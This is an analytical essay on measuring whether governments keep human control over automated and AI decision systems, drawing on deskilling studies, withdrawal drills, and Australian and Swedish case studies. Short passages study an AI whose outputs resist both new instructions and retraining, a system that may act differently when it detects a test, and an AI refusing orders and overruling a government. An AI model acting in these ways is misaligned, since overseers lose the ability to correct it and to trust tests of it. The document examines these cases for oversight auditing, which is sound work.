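*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the study a "contested first signal" and adds that two other measures did not decline significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the average number of adenomas per procedure fell by a fifth and narrowly missed statistical significance, so it hardly counts against the finding. The number of advanced adenomas did not change at all, which is a stronger objection.

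*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of 13 doctors and 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before using AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9 and 36.3 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. The trial could still have missed a modest loss, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a detection rate as low as about 23 per cent.

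Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once people go back to working alone. If that is right, an office that suddenly lost its AI would do worst in the first days and then recover. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

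### Pilots who seldom navigate

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away different automatic systems. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The 16 pilots could still steer well. When they flew an arrival without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses, although just two of them said they ever practised flying this way. They did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, and only one completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error.

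The researchers also secretly switched off the cockpit's fault warnings and gave each pilot a faulty altimeter. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, which were working, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height.

Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots' well-learned hand-eye skills need only occasional practice, while their ability to keep track of a procedure and diagnose faults fades without regular use. Deciding a benefit claim relies more on the second kind of skill, since the official has to notice which document is missing and work out which rule applies next. The study has no test results from before the pilots began using automation, so it can't establish how much skill they had lost.

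Pilots who had rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the faults no better than other pilots, possibly because that training covers only a few familiar failures. An agency that rehearsed the same AI breakdown every year might likewise leave its officials unprepared for a different one.

### Office workers and programmers

There is little evidence about government officials. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) warns that caseworkers who rely on a capable AI assistant may lose their skills, but it bases this on research in other fields rather than measurements of caseworkers.

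The closest case is an IT services firm that stopped using software that had automated its accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the accountants' loss of skill stayed hidden while the software ran, then disrupted their daily work once the firm dropped it. Rinta-Kahila told Digital Nation, in *AI and skillsets*, that managers had expected the accountants to be able to do fixed-asset accounting, but they could not, and clients suffered. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) warns that workers and managers may both fail to acknowledge that automation is eroding skills.

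Performance figures can look excellent while people lose the skill to work without AI. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year with 42 cancer-care professionals who had begun planning radiation treatment with AI. Planning became 15 per cent faster and the plans improved on standard measures, yet one specialist said "my intuition is rusting" and admitted approving plans too quickly. The evidence of declining skill comes from people's own accounts rather than tests, but a manager who watched only the speed and quality of the plans would have had no reason to check for it.

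Most studies of programmers look at people who are still learning. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students did a coding assessment, and those with AI scored 89 per cent, against 69 per cent for those without it. Two days later, the AI group scored 39 per cent on a test of what they remembered, and the others scored 52 per cent. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers, in which those who used AI came away worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. *Agents That Teach* (2026) reports that the AI users scored 17 per cent lower on a later test, and that people who had handed over all the coding did worst.

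*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites another experiment, in which some people used AI without restrictions and others had more structured help. The two groups were equally productive when building software, but when they later had to maintain it without AI, the unrestricted group failed 77 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the other group.

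Recruits are a bigger worry than veterans because an official who joined after AI arrived may never learn to decide claims without it. An official who had already decided claims for ten years may get out of practice, but has at least learned the work.

People's ability to work without AI seems to depend on how they use it as well as how much. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was removed. Their skill was more closely linked to how much reasoning they had done themselves than to how often they had asked for help. Agencies that check whether officials defer to AI by having them record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's may therefore also be helping them maintain their skills.

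Surveys could give an early warning by asking staff which parts of the job they still do. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software developers reported that with AI they read less documentation, stepped through code less often and had less control over its design, but solved hard problems on their own about as often as before. People may misjudge their own habits, though, and only a test can show whether they can still do the work.

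### How to run a withdrawal drill

A withdrawal drill takes AI away from some of an office's work for a set period and measures what happens. It could run as follows:

1. The tester chooses a period, say four weeks, and writes down in advance what accuracy and speed would be acceptable. Urgent claims stay out of the drill.
2. The office sends a random tenth of new claims to a randomly chosen tenth of its officials, who handle nothing else for the four weeks. Volunteers would probably be the people most confident of working alone.
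3. Technicians switch off everything that the AI supplies for those claims, including summaries, sorting and draft letters.
4. The AI still processes the claims in the background and stores its recommendations where the officials can't see them. Wang and Baiocchi call this silent deployment. It lets the tester compare what people and the AI would do with the same claim.
5. The tester records the time each claim takes, the number waiting, and every obstacle, such as a missing form or an archive that nobody can open.
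6. Experts re-decide a random sample of claims from both parts of the office without knowing which officials had AI.

Drill results should be compared with officials' performance both with AI and before the office adopted it. Suppose officials were 93 per cent accurate before adoption, are 96 per cent accurate with AI, and manage 90 per cent in the drill. Of the 6 points lost in the drill, 3 are the improvement the AI had brought and 3 are a decline in what officials achieve alone. Performance can therefore drop sharply in a drill even if nobody's skill has declined. In the Los Angeles court experiment, law students with an AI assistant were faster and more accurate, so taking it away would presumably make them slower and less accurate from the first day.

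The comparison with the past is the weaker of the two, because the rules and the mix of claims may have changed. Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect avoids this by comparing people who work at the same time:

skilling effect = accuracy of officials who have just lost the AI − accuracy of officials who never had it

A negative figure means using the AI has left officials worse at the job, and a positive one means they have learned from it. An agency can calculate this only if it keeps some officials off the AI from the start, so it has to plan the test before it introduces the system. If officials lose access to the AI on different dates, the tester can also see whether two years of use does more harm than six months.

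The Polish and Norwegian results are a good reason to report each week separately. The first week's results are the best guide to how people would perform in a sudden outage, and the fourth week's give some idea of how quickly they recover.

Officials who know they are in a drill may try harder than usual. A small drill also misses shortages that appear only when everyone loses the AI at once. For example, four officials may cope well by repeatedly phoning the one colleague who remembers the old rules, but forty could not.

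Regular practice could make such drills less disruptive. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work with the AI off and audit performance with and without it as separate indicators. In a reply printed alongside the letter, Budzyń and two colleagues agree that their own findings need testing in better trials.

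### When accuracy holds but output falls to a fifth

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day. Its drill covers a tenth of the work, and the last column scales the results up to the whole office.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Claims per official per day | 8 | 25 | 5 |
| Claims decided per day | 800 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 94% |

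Without AI, the officials decide claims as accurately as their predecessors did, but they get through only 200 a day, a fifth of the current volume. The backlog would grow by 800 claims a day and reach 16,000 after 20 working days. Someone who applied then would wait 80 working days for an answer, which could harm a claimant with no other income as much as a wrong refusal. An auditor who checked only accuracy would miss this delay and conclude that the officials could manage without AI.

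Throughput alone would be just as misleading, because the same 40 officials could clear all 1,000 claims a day by approving everything. Fallback capacity should therefore be measured as the share of normal volume that an office can decide at a stated minimum accuracy. With a minimum of 94 per cent, this office has a fallback capacity of 20 per cent.

The drill would need to be large enough to support that figure. Four officials deciding five claims a day for 20 days would produce 400 decisions, so the measured accuracy would have a margin of error of at least 2 percentage points either way. If the true accuracy were 92 per cent, the office would miss its minimum.

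The table also shows that this office's shortfall comes mostly from having too few staff, which training alone would not fix. Refresher training might bring the officials back to eight claims a day, but 40 of them would still decide only 320. Clearing 1,000 a day at that speed would take 125 people.

An office that can decide 20 per cent of its 1,000 daily claims without AI may be able to manage a short emergency. If 150 of each day's claims are urgent, officials could decide those and postpone the rest until a replacement system is ready. They would first have to identify the urgent claims, which takes time and may be something the AI used to do.

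### Slower signs in staffing records

Agencies can't run drills every month, but staffing records can show which way their capacity is heading.

The share of staff hired since the AI arrived is easy to calculate from payroll data. If a tenth of an office's staff leave each year and new recruits replace them, the share who worked there before the AI is

0.9 × 0.9 × … (once for each year)

or 59 per cent after five years and 35 per cent after ten. This can raise a false alarm if recruits learned the work elsewhere. It can also miss a problem, because someone who joined 20 years ago may not have decided a claim alone for the last ten. Aviation has a stricter test. Casner and colleagues note that pilots may not fly on instruments after more than six months without practice. An agency could similarly count only officials who have decided some claims unaided in the past six months.

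The fewer people an office has who can train others, the longer it would take to rebuild. The office in the example would need 85 more officials to handle its claims at the old speed. If each trainer can teach five recruits in six months, ten trainers would finish in a year. Two trainers would need four and a half years, unless some of their first recruits became trainers. An office can go from ten trainers to two through ordinary retirements while the quality of its decisions stays the same.

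Auditors can also count the posts that an agency has abolished or left vacant because of automation, using the reasons given in its budget papers. These reasons may be unreliable, since an agency that ran out of money might attribute the cuts to AI. Cuts are easier to reverse if the officials moved to a nearby office and could return within days than if they retired. *AI Debris* (2026) warns organisations against assuming that human capability returns by itself once they remove an AI system.

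Whether an organisation can replace its senior staff also depends on whether other organisations train junior ones. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, predicts that organisations that stop hiring junior developers now will have no senior ones in five to ten years. One organisation could avoid this by recruiting from its rivals, but not if they had all stopped training people too. Benefits offices in different regions would face the same difficulty if they all cut their junior posts at once.

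### Whether it matters if skills disappear

Societies have given up many skills without much harm. Few people can navigate by the stars, and accountants no longer add long columns of figures by hand. Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, argues that people must give up obsolete skills to get the benefits of automation. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in colonoscopy to calculators and autopilots. They say that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people turn their attention to other parts, and that this "skill reallocation" is not harmful in itself. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds that the record of earlier technologies is strong evidence against fears of deskilling.

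Maintaining officials' skills takes salaries and training time. If the AI is more accurate than people, each real claim that officials decide alone for practice also carries a greater risk of a mistake. An agency that can switch to another vendor within days may reasonably decide it doesn't need enough staff to run the whole service without AI.

This argument fails when judging the machine takes the same skill as doing the work. Someone who has forgotten long division can still check a calculator with a rough estimate or a second calculator. But an official who wants to know whether the AI was right to refuse a disability claim has to read the file and apply the rules, which is the same work as deciding the claim. The pilots who followed a faulty altimeter were in a similar position, because the habit of comparing instruments would have protected them. Penttinen also accepts this limit, and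 considers the loss of expertise a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they don't sufficiently understand. People can already complete work without understanding it, as users of coding agents did in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026).

On some tasks, later events reveal mistakes even if officials can no longer do the work themselves. Anyone can compare a weather forecast with the weather, and an agency can check a prediction that a jobseeker will find work within six months by waiting six months. But after most refusals of disability claims, no later event shows whether the decision was right. The claimant may appeal, but then someone else has to judge the file.

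Checking an AI system's decisions takes far fewer people than replacing the system. In an office that handles 1,000 claims a day, four experts who each re-decided five randomly chosen claims a day would cover about 400 a month, enough to notice if the AI's error rate doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. A government could therefore still check the AI after most of its officials had lost the skill to decide claims, as long as it kept a small group in practice. But that group would be too small to run the service without AI.

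The experts also have to learn the work independently of the AI. Tests with seeded errors and audits of ordinary cases both rely on experts to supply the right answers. If those experts learned the job by reading the AI's drafts, they might share its mistakes and mark them as correct.

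## Whether governments and citizens can still change what the systems do

Experts who can spot an AI system's mistakes are useful only if the government can then correct the system. The most direct test of de facto AI rule may be whose decision stands when officials disagree with the system, because it is hard to tell which of them is in charge while they agree.

The disagreement has to be about how the system behaves in general. A caseworker who overturns one refusal changes that claimant's result, but the system may go on refusing similar claims.

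An analyst can measure how long a government order takes to change an AI system's outputs, whether the outputs change after elections and new laws, how often governments have stopped a system, and what happens when citizens appeal. These measures need a comparison with offices that don't use AI, because civil servants sometimes ignore ministers too.

### From an order to a verified change

Response time is the number of days between a lawful order and a verified change in the system's outputs. An auditor could measure it as follows:

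1. Before the order takes effect, collect a few hundred closed cases in which the old and new rules require different answers.
2. Run them through the live system and record the results. Language models can answer the same case differently each time, so each case needs several runs.
3. After the order, run the same cases every week until, say, 95 per cent come out as the new rule requires.
4. Run other cases that the order should not affect, to check that nothing else has changed.

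The delay should be measured until the system's outputs change, even if the programmers report earlier that they have finished. An Australian case shows why this matters. Jobseekers there can lose their benefits if they repeatedly miss appointments or other required tasks. Until April 2022, the law required the authorities to impose this penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the wording from "must" to "may", so that officials could spare someone who, for example, missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

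The software, which followed written rules and was not AI, stayed the same after the law changed. When an official recorded that a jobseeker had no excuse, the software cancelled the payment without anyone considering whether cancellation was appropriate. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 964 people lost their payments this way before the employment department paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024, 818 days after the new law took effect.

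For about 17 months of that time, nobody noticed the problem. Outside lawyers found it in September 2023 while advising on something else, and the department then took almost ten months to act. The quality checks missed it because the staff running them assumed the automation matched the law. Officials also believed parliament had only meant to support existing practice, so they never asked for changes to the software.

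A long response time is therefore weak evidence of AI rule. The auditor needs to split it into the time people took to notice the problem, to decide what to do, and to change the system. In this case the first two account for nearly all of the delay.

The same software also shows why the auditor should run cases that the order should not affect. In April 2020 the department's IT staff found an error that kept people in the penalty phase too long. The department's fixes for this and a related error, released in August and September 2023, caused a new error that wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. The Point (2026) reports that the government later announced A$44 million to resolve problems with the system, most of it for human decision-makers.

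### After an election or a new law

A new government may want the system to decide hundreds of cases differently. The overall refusal rate is a poor guide to whether the government has succeeded, because the rate also changes with the economy and with who applies. Running the same set of closed cases through the system before and after the change avoids this problem.

Suppose a new law requires payment in 120 of 1,000 closed cases that the system had refused. If the system now pays 90 of those 120, it has made 75 per cent of the required changes. The auditor should also record changes that nobody ordered. If a routine update from the vendor reverses another 110 decisions, it has changed more decisions than the law did.

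An election is a useful test of control only if the winners want the systems to make different decisions. If a new government is happy with the existing decisions, an auditor can't tell from unchanged outputs who controls them. The auditor therefore has to write down what the government wants before looking at the results.

A dispute in Australia shows that it also matters whose wishes count. Since November 2025, a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has decided how much funding older people get for care at home. Human assessors enter the information, but they cannot override the result even if they consider it clinically inappropriate. The national audit office (ANAO) describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, and the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, insists that it is not AI.

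A Senate inquiry heard that the assessors lost their power to override the tool because of a decision made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. By early July 2026, Rae had agreed to allow reviews in extenuating circumstances. The Senate had also passed a bill to restore human oversight, but the government had enough votes to block it in the lower house, Brown reports in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*.

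On 26 October the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and recommended a law allowing officials to replace the tool's result with their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). A narrower review route for exceptional circumstances is expected to open in January 2027. In November a Senate committee also called for a law letting assessors override the tool, according to Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

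Assessors, senators and the Ombudsman have all pushed for a change, but the algorithm's result is still final in most cases because the government wants it to be. The department says that funding is limited and that a standard method distributes it more consistently. The government could restore the override by supporting the Senate's bill, so this is a dispute between people over how much to rely on a formula.

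It is also unclear whether the assessors would do better. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use this information to reproduce the results. Until they can, outsiders will find it hard to verify that any promised change has happened.

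The department is giving assessors a partial way round the rule by letting them reopen and amend a completed assessment. Critics call this a workaround, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Like the Polish counsellors who chose answers to get a particular profile, assessors can influence the result through what they enter, but they cannot overrule it.

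### The record of suspended systems

A government that has stopped several automated systems can probably stop another. A suspension record would list each system that a government suspended or withdrew, who first raised the problem and when, who forced the decision, how long it took, and whether the system was later reinstated. Carnegie UK's *Automating Public Services* (2022), a study of cancelled systems and the lessons from them, is a possible model.

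Sweden's social insurance agency used machine learning to select people for fraud investigations. The system dates from 2013, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. One model gave risk scores to parents who claimed a benefit for looking after sick children, and a high enough score triggered an investigation. An audit office survey of 13 Swedish agencies found no AI in their automated decisions in 2019, but a count of decisions could easily miss a model that only selects people for investigation.

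In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of more than 6,000 people whom the model had flagged in 2017. The model had disproportionately flagged women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university education. It was also more likely to flag innocent people in these groups than other innocent people.

The agency had heard similar warnings before. In 2018 its supervisory authority concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally, but the agency rejected the finding. In 2020 its data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal.

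Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse article as one of the reasons. The agency under investigation replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY's decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), closed the case on 18 November without issuing an order or deciding whether the model had been legal.

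The timing suggests that the journalists and the regulator forced the withdrawal, but this is not certain. The agency told Computer Weekly that it stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it had no plans to bring the model back because it now received absence data from employers. A suspension record should include both explanations. A record limited to systems that a court or regulator had ordered an agency to stop using would omit this one.

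Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering supposed benefit overpayments, is an older comparison that did not use machine learning. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had truthfully reported no income. It could then demand money that the person did not owe. A royal commission later found that removing people from the process was "a key factor in the harm it did".

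| System | Type | Problem raised | Stopped | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's income averaging | Written rules | Widespread public complaints, January 2017 | November 2019, during a court challenge | 34 months |
| Australian benefit cancellations | Written rules | Outside lawyers, September 2023 | July 2024, by the department | Almost 10 months |
| Swedish fraud model | Machine learning | Journalists, November 2024 | About the end of July 2025, by the agency during an inquiry | 8 months |

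The machine-learning system was stopped the fastest, and Robodebt lasted longest even though its formula was simple enough for any minister to understand and abandon. These few cases give no reason to think that AI is harder to stop than ordinary software. The times also depend on the starting date used. Stopping the Swedish model took about seven years if counted from the 2018 warning.

A record of suspensions leaves out systems that survived criticism. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that Britain's welfare department launched a tool about five years ago to help detect fraud in Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, and that the tool has faced criticism ever since. Averaging only the time taken to withdraw systems would make governments look more responsive than they are. It would be better to list every system in which an auditor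 or court has confirmed a serious fault and report the share that the government fixed or stopped within a year.

Abandoned experiments should be listed separately, because dropping a prototype is much easier than stopping a system that already handles a million claims. Tech Monitor reports that the same British department dropped six AI prototypes after difficulties with scale, reliability and testing. This is good evidence that officials can reject AI before they rely on it.

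### Citizens' appeals

Ministers and regulators can change a whole system, but most citizens can only challenge decisions in their own cases. Three figures measure how much those challenges achieve: the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, the share of those appeals that a human reviews from scratch, and the share of those reviews that succeed. Their product is the share of adverse decisions reversed on appeal.

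If people appeal 100 of 10,000 refusals (1 per cent), a person reviews 60 of those appeals afresh, and half of the 60 succeed, then appeals reverse 30 refusals, or 0.3 per cent of the total.

In a fresh review, someone looks at the evidence and can reach a different answer. A reviewer who just types the same information into the same software will probably get the same result. Successful appeals should also be sorted by cause, because an appeal won when the reviewer disagrees with the formula shows that a person can overrule the system, while one won because an assessor ticked the wrong box corrects the input.

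Australia's aged-care tool shows how much the choice of denominator matters. In March 2026 Minister Rae cited 800 requests for review out of 180,000 assessments, or 0.4 per cent, as reassurance in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026). But the 180,000 presumably include many people who got what they wanted, so the share of dissatisfied people who asked for a review must be higher.

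By early June, the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests it had received, according to Aged Care Guide. Reviewers had changed the result in 132, or 22 per cent of the finalised requests. However, people had withdrawn 215 requests, and another 102 came from people with no legal standing to ask. Reviewers had confirmed the original result in only 92 cases, so 59 per cent of the 224 requests that ended with a ruling on the result succeeded.

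People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so this does not mean that 59 per cent of all the tool's results were wrong. The withdrawals are also ambiguous, because some people may have got a new assessment while others may have given up.

Few appeals can mean that people are satisfied, or that they don't know they could complain. The Swedish parents could not object to the fraud model because they did not know an algorithm had flagged them. Anders Viseth, the official in charge of the model, argued that an investigation was no disadvantage because a human always made the final decision. But the investigations delayed payments, and people could not easily appeal being selected for one.

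An auditor can check whether a low number of appeals reflects satisfaction or ignorance by having experts re-decide a random sample of refusals. If 8 per cent of the sample is wrong, an office with 10,000 refusals has made about 800 mistakes. If appeals reversed 30 of those, they would correct less than 4 per cent, and the low number of appeals would not show that the system is working well.

The agency could also run an experiment in which it sends a random half of the people it refuses a letter stating plainly that AI helped to decide their claim and how to challenge the result. If appeals rise from 1 to 4 per cent in that group, many people had not known enough to appeal. If the additional appeals succeed as often as the others, the agency has been wrongly refusing people who would not have appealed without the clearer letter. If appeals don't rise, it is more likely that people are satisfied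 with the decisions, although some may be too ill, busy or frightened to appeal however clear the letter is.

### Who rules when officials cannot change a system

If officials have tried to change a system's decisions and failed, the ruler might be the AI, the company that developed it, or a leader who controls it by bypassing the officials. To find out which, an investigator can check who can change how the system is trained, what instructions it gets, and who has access to it.

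Training shapes a model's general behavior. The developer usually controls it, although an agency may be able to train its own copy further. Instructions include the standing text that tells the model how to handle claims, and settings such as the score at which a claim is treated as suspicious. The vendor may write some and the agency others, and a minister may dictate them. Access covers who may use the system and for what purposes, and who can switch it off. The developer can limit access through its terms of use, a government can cancel a contract, and a court can suspend either decision.

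The dispute between the US government and Anthropic was largely about access, and the president, the developer and a judge each affected who could use Claude or what for. After President Trump's ban, GSA, which buys technology for federal agencies, announced that it was removing Anthropic's products from its AI platform and main purchasing list. A court paused the ban 27 days later, and GSA restored them. The court later found that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally punished the company for insisting on its usage limits, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). These events don't show who controlled Claude's answers once someone was using it.

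For that, the investigator needs evidence about the outputs:

| Possible ruler | Evidence in the records | Evidence from tests |
|---|---|---|
| A leader | The leader's staff set the instructions or blocked other people's requests to change them | Outputs follow the leader's instructions whichever model the agency uses |
| The developer | The developer chose the disputed behaviour, or knew about it and refused to change it | Outputs barely change when the agency rewrites the instructions, but change as intended when the developer retrains the model |
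| The AI | Nobody chose or predicted the behaviour, and attempts to change it failed | New instructions and retraining both fail to produce the intended change |

For example, a minister might order that an AI's refusal rate on a fixed set of closed cases be cut from 30 to 20 per cent. If giving the AI new instructions achieves this, the minister is in control. If the rate falls only to 29 per cent but the developer can retrain the model to reach 20, control depends on whether the developer will do so when asked. If the rate is still 29 per cent after retraining, nobody controls these decisions, and the AI determines them in practice.

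Being able to change a system is different from using that ability. A developer could probably alter how its model treats disability claims, but it may never have looked at any. If nobody at the company knew what the model was doing, it would be odd to say that the company was ruling the benefits office. The company is much more clearly responsible once officials have reported a problem and it has refused to fix it. The same applies to a leader who learns about a pattern of refusals and decides to let it continue.

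By this standard, the Australian government rules through the aged-care tool, because it knows that assessors object and has kept most of the restrictions. The jobseekers' penalty software is a harder case. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, a June 2025 review by the consultancy Deloitte found that the system had become increasingly unstable and more likely to produce unintended results. The software imposed some penalties that nobody had chosen, but no AI was involved. An investigator who finds behaviour that nobody wanted therefore has to rule out ordinary software faults before blaming an AI model's judgement.

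### When the system obeys one person

A government that can change its AI systems quickly can still be open to abuse. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) warn in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would "let leaders wear the state like an exoskeleton" and bypass human checks and balances.

A president who wants to punish opponents today needs many officials to cooperate. Some may refuse, delay, resign or tell a journalist. If AI systems did these officials' work, one change to the systems' instructions might alter every tax audit or benefit decision in the country by the next morning. This could concentrate power in the president, though it would not be AI rule, because a person would be deciding.

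A government whose AI systems respond mainly to its leader would still score well on overall response time, so an auditor should measure response time separately for orders from the head of government, new laws and court rulings. If the leader's orders take effect in a day and court rulings take three months, the systems are responsive mainly to the leader. The auditor should also check how many people have to approve a change to the systems' instructions and whether anyone outside the leader's office can see the change, because a person who can change the instructions alone and in secret can decide the outcome regardless of what everyone else wants.

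Another test is to give unlawful orders to a copy of the system that has no connection to real payments. A tester could tell it to delay payments in districts that voted for the opposition, and record whether it complies and whether anyone receives an alert. A system that detects the test may not behave as it would in real use.

Some people would see more obedience as an improvement. Voters choose a leader to carry out a programme, and officials who obstruct it may be protecting their own interests rather than the law. An AI system that faithfully carried out lawful policies could make elections matter more. But obedience is dangerous when an order is unlawful, so someone has to decide which orders are lawful.

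If the developer decides, as Anthropic tried to do with its limits on military use, a private company gains a veto over an elected government. Lazar and Cuéllar also worry that AI agents could give a handful of firms unprecedented leverage over the state. If the AI system decides, it can protect citizens from a leader who breaks the law, but the government has given it some authority over what the state may do. If courts or independent officials decide, authority stays with people, but those courts or officials must be able to see the orders and stop the system in time.

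An auditor can at least record every order that a system or its developer refuses, and whether a court later finds the order lawful. This record shows whether the refusals mostly block unlawful orders, which protects the law, or lawful ones, which means the system or its developer is overruling the government.

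## Combining the indicators and deciding when to raise an alarm

An auditor who has measured a ministry's AI share, catch rate, fallback capacity and response time may find signs of de facto AI rule in some of the figures but not in others. Someone then has to assess the figures together and decide whether to raise an alarm. Political scientists and economists have dealt with similar problems when judging who really ruled a country, how democratic it was and how independent its central bank was.

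### Naming a country's effective ruler

The Archigos dataset lists the effective leader of each independent country since 1875. In *Introducing Archigos*, Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza define the effective leader as the person who exercised power in practice. By default, they choose the prime minister in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential one, and usually the party chairman in a communist state. They depart from this default when the evidence points to someone else. Rafael Trujillo was not formally president of the Dominican Republic between August 1938 and May 1942, but they regard him as its ruler throughout because he kept control behind the scenes.

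Contested cases require judgement, so Goemans and colleagues publish their reasons and references. The case descriptions run to almost 900 pages, according to the dataset's website, *Archigos*. An auditor of AI could similarly presume that the official who signs a decision made it, unless tests show otherwise, and publish the reasons so that the ministry or its critics can dispute them.

Archigos names only one leader per country at a time. In a ministry, officials might settle half of the decisions and AI the other half, so the auditor would have to judge each kind of decision separately. The default also stands unless someone looks further. Trujillo's power was widely known, but an office could follow its AI system for years without anyone writing about it.

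### Governor turnover and central bank independence

Many governments give their central bank legal independence so that it can keep prices stable even when ministers have other priorities. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the laws of up to 72 countries on 16 points, such as who can dismiss the bank's governor. Argentina's law scored slightly above the median and gave the governor a four-year term. In practice, Argentine governors offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and lasted about a year on average.

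The three economists therefore also counted how often each country changed its central bank governor. Argentina averaged 0.93 changes a year between 1950 and 1989. They suggested that independence declines seriously somewhere above 0.2 to 0.25 changes a year. Most countries go at least four years between elections, and a government can more easily influence a governor who stays in office for less time than it does.

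Low turnover is harder to interpret, because a governor who does what ministers want may keep the job for a long time. Cukierman and colleagues suspected this had happened in Iceland, which changed its governor once in 29 years. A low override rate is ambiguous in the same way.

*Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007), a study of 137 countries, concluded that turnover of central bank governors is a poor indicator of central bank independence. High turnover went with high inflation in developing countries, which had seemed to support the indicator, but the study found that inflation itself makes a government more likely to replace the governor. Similarly, if offices with many overrides also make many mistakes, the overrides may be causing the mistakes or responding to them.

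Cukierman and colleagues had a third measure, a questionnaire for monetary policy specialists, and found that the three hardly agreed. The rank correlation with turnover was 0.00 for the legal scores and 0.07 for the questionnaire, where 0 means no relationship. They thought each measure captured a different aspect of independence, so combining them would help. That may be right, but measures also fail to correlate when some of them measure something else. An analyst who found no relationship between catch rates, fallback capacity and response times across 50 offices would need a separate argument that the average of the three measured "human control".

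### Experts who use the same scale differently

Some questions about AI rule, such as whether ministers still start policies of their own, may need expert judgement. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, has long relied on such judgement. For each country, it asks roughly five experts to rate things that nobody can look up, such as how far the state refrains from killing its political opponents.

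One expert's "somewhat" may be another's "mostly", as Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, explain. In their model, each expert perceives the true level, *z*, with some error, and then compares this perception with personal cutoffs between the categories. If experts rated how far officials were in charge of a ministry, the chance that one of them would answer "mostly" or higher would be

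1 − *F*((*τ* − *z*) ÷ *σ*)

Here *τ* is the expert's cutoff for "mostly", *σ* is the typical size of that expert's errors, and *F* gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. Suppose *z* and *σ* are both 0.5. For the same ministry, a lenient expert with a cutoff of 0.2 will answer "mostly" or higher 73 per cent of the time, while a strict expert with a cutoff of 0.8 will do so 27 per cent of the time. A plain average of their ratings would therefore depend on how many lenient experts the project happened to recruit.

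V-Dem estimates the cutoffs partly by asking experts to rate vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary countries. Everyone can rate these without special knowledge, so differences in the ratings reflect differences in how people use the scale. Some experts also rate a second country. The model then adjusts for each expert's cutoffs, gives less weight to erratic experts and reports a range of uncertainty. For the Netherlands, the model clearly separated the years of Nazi occupation from those before and after, whereas plain averages of the ratings had such wide ranges that these periods overlapped.

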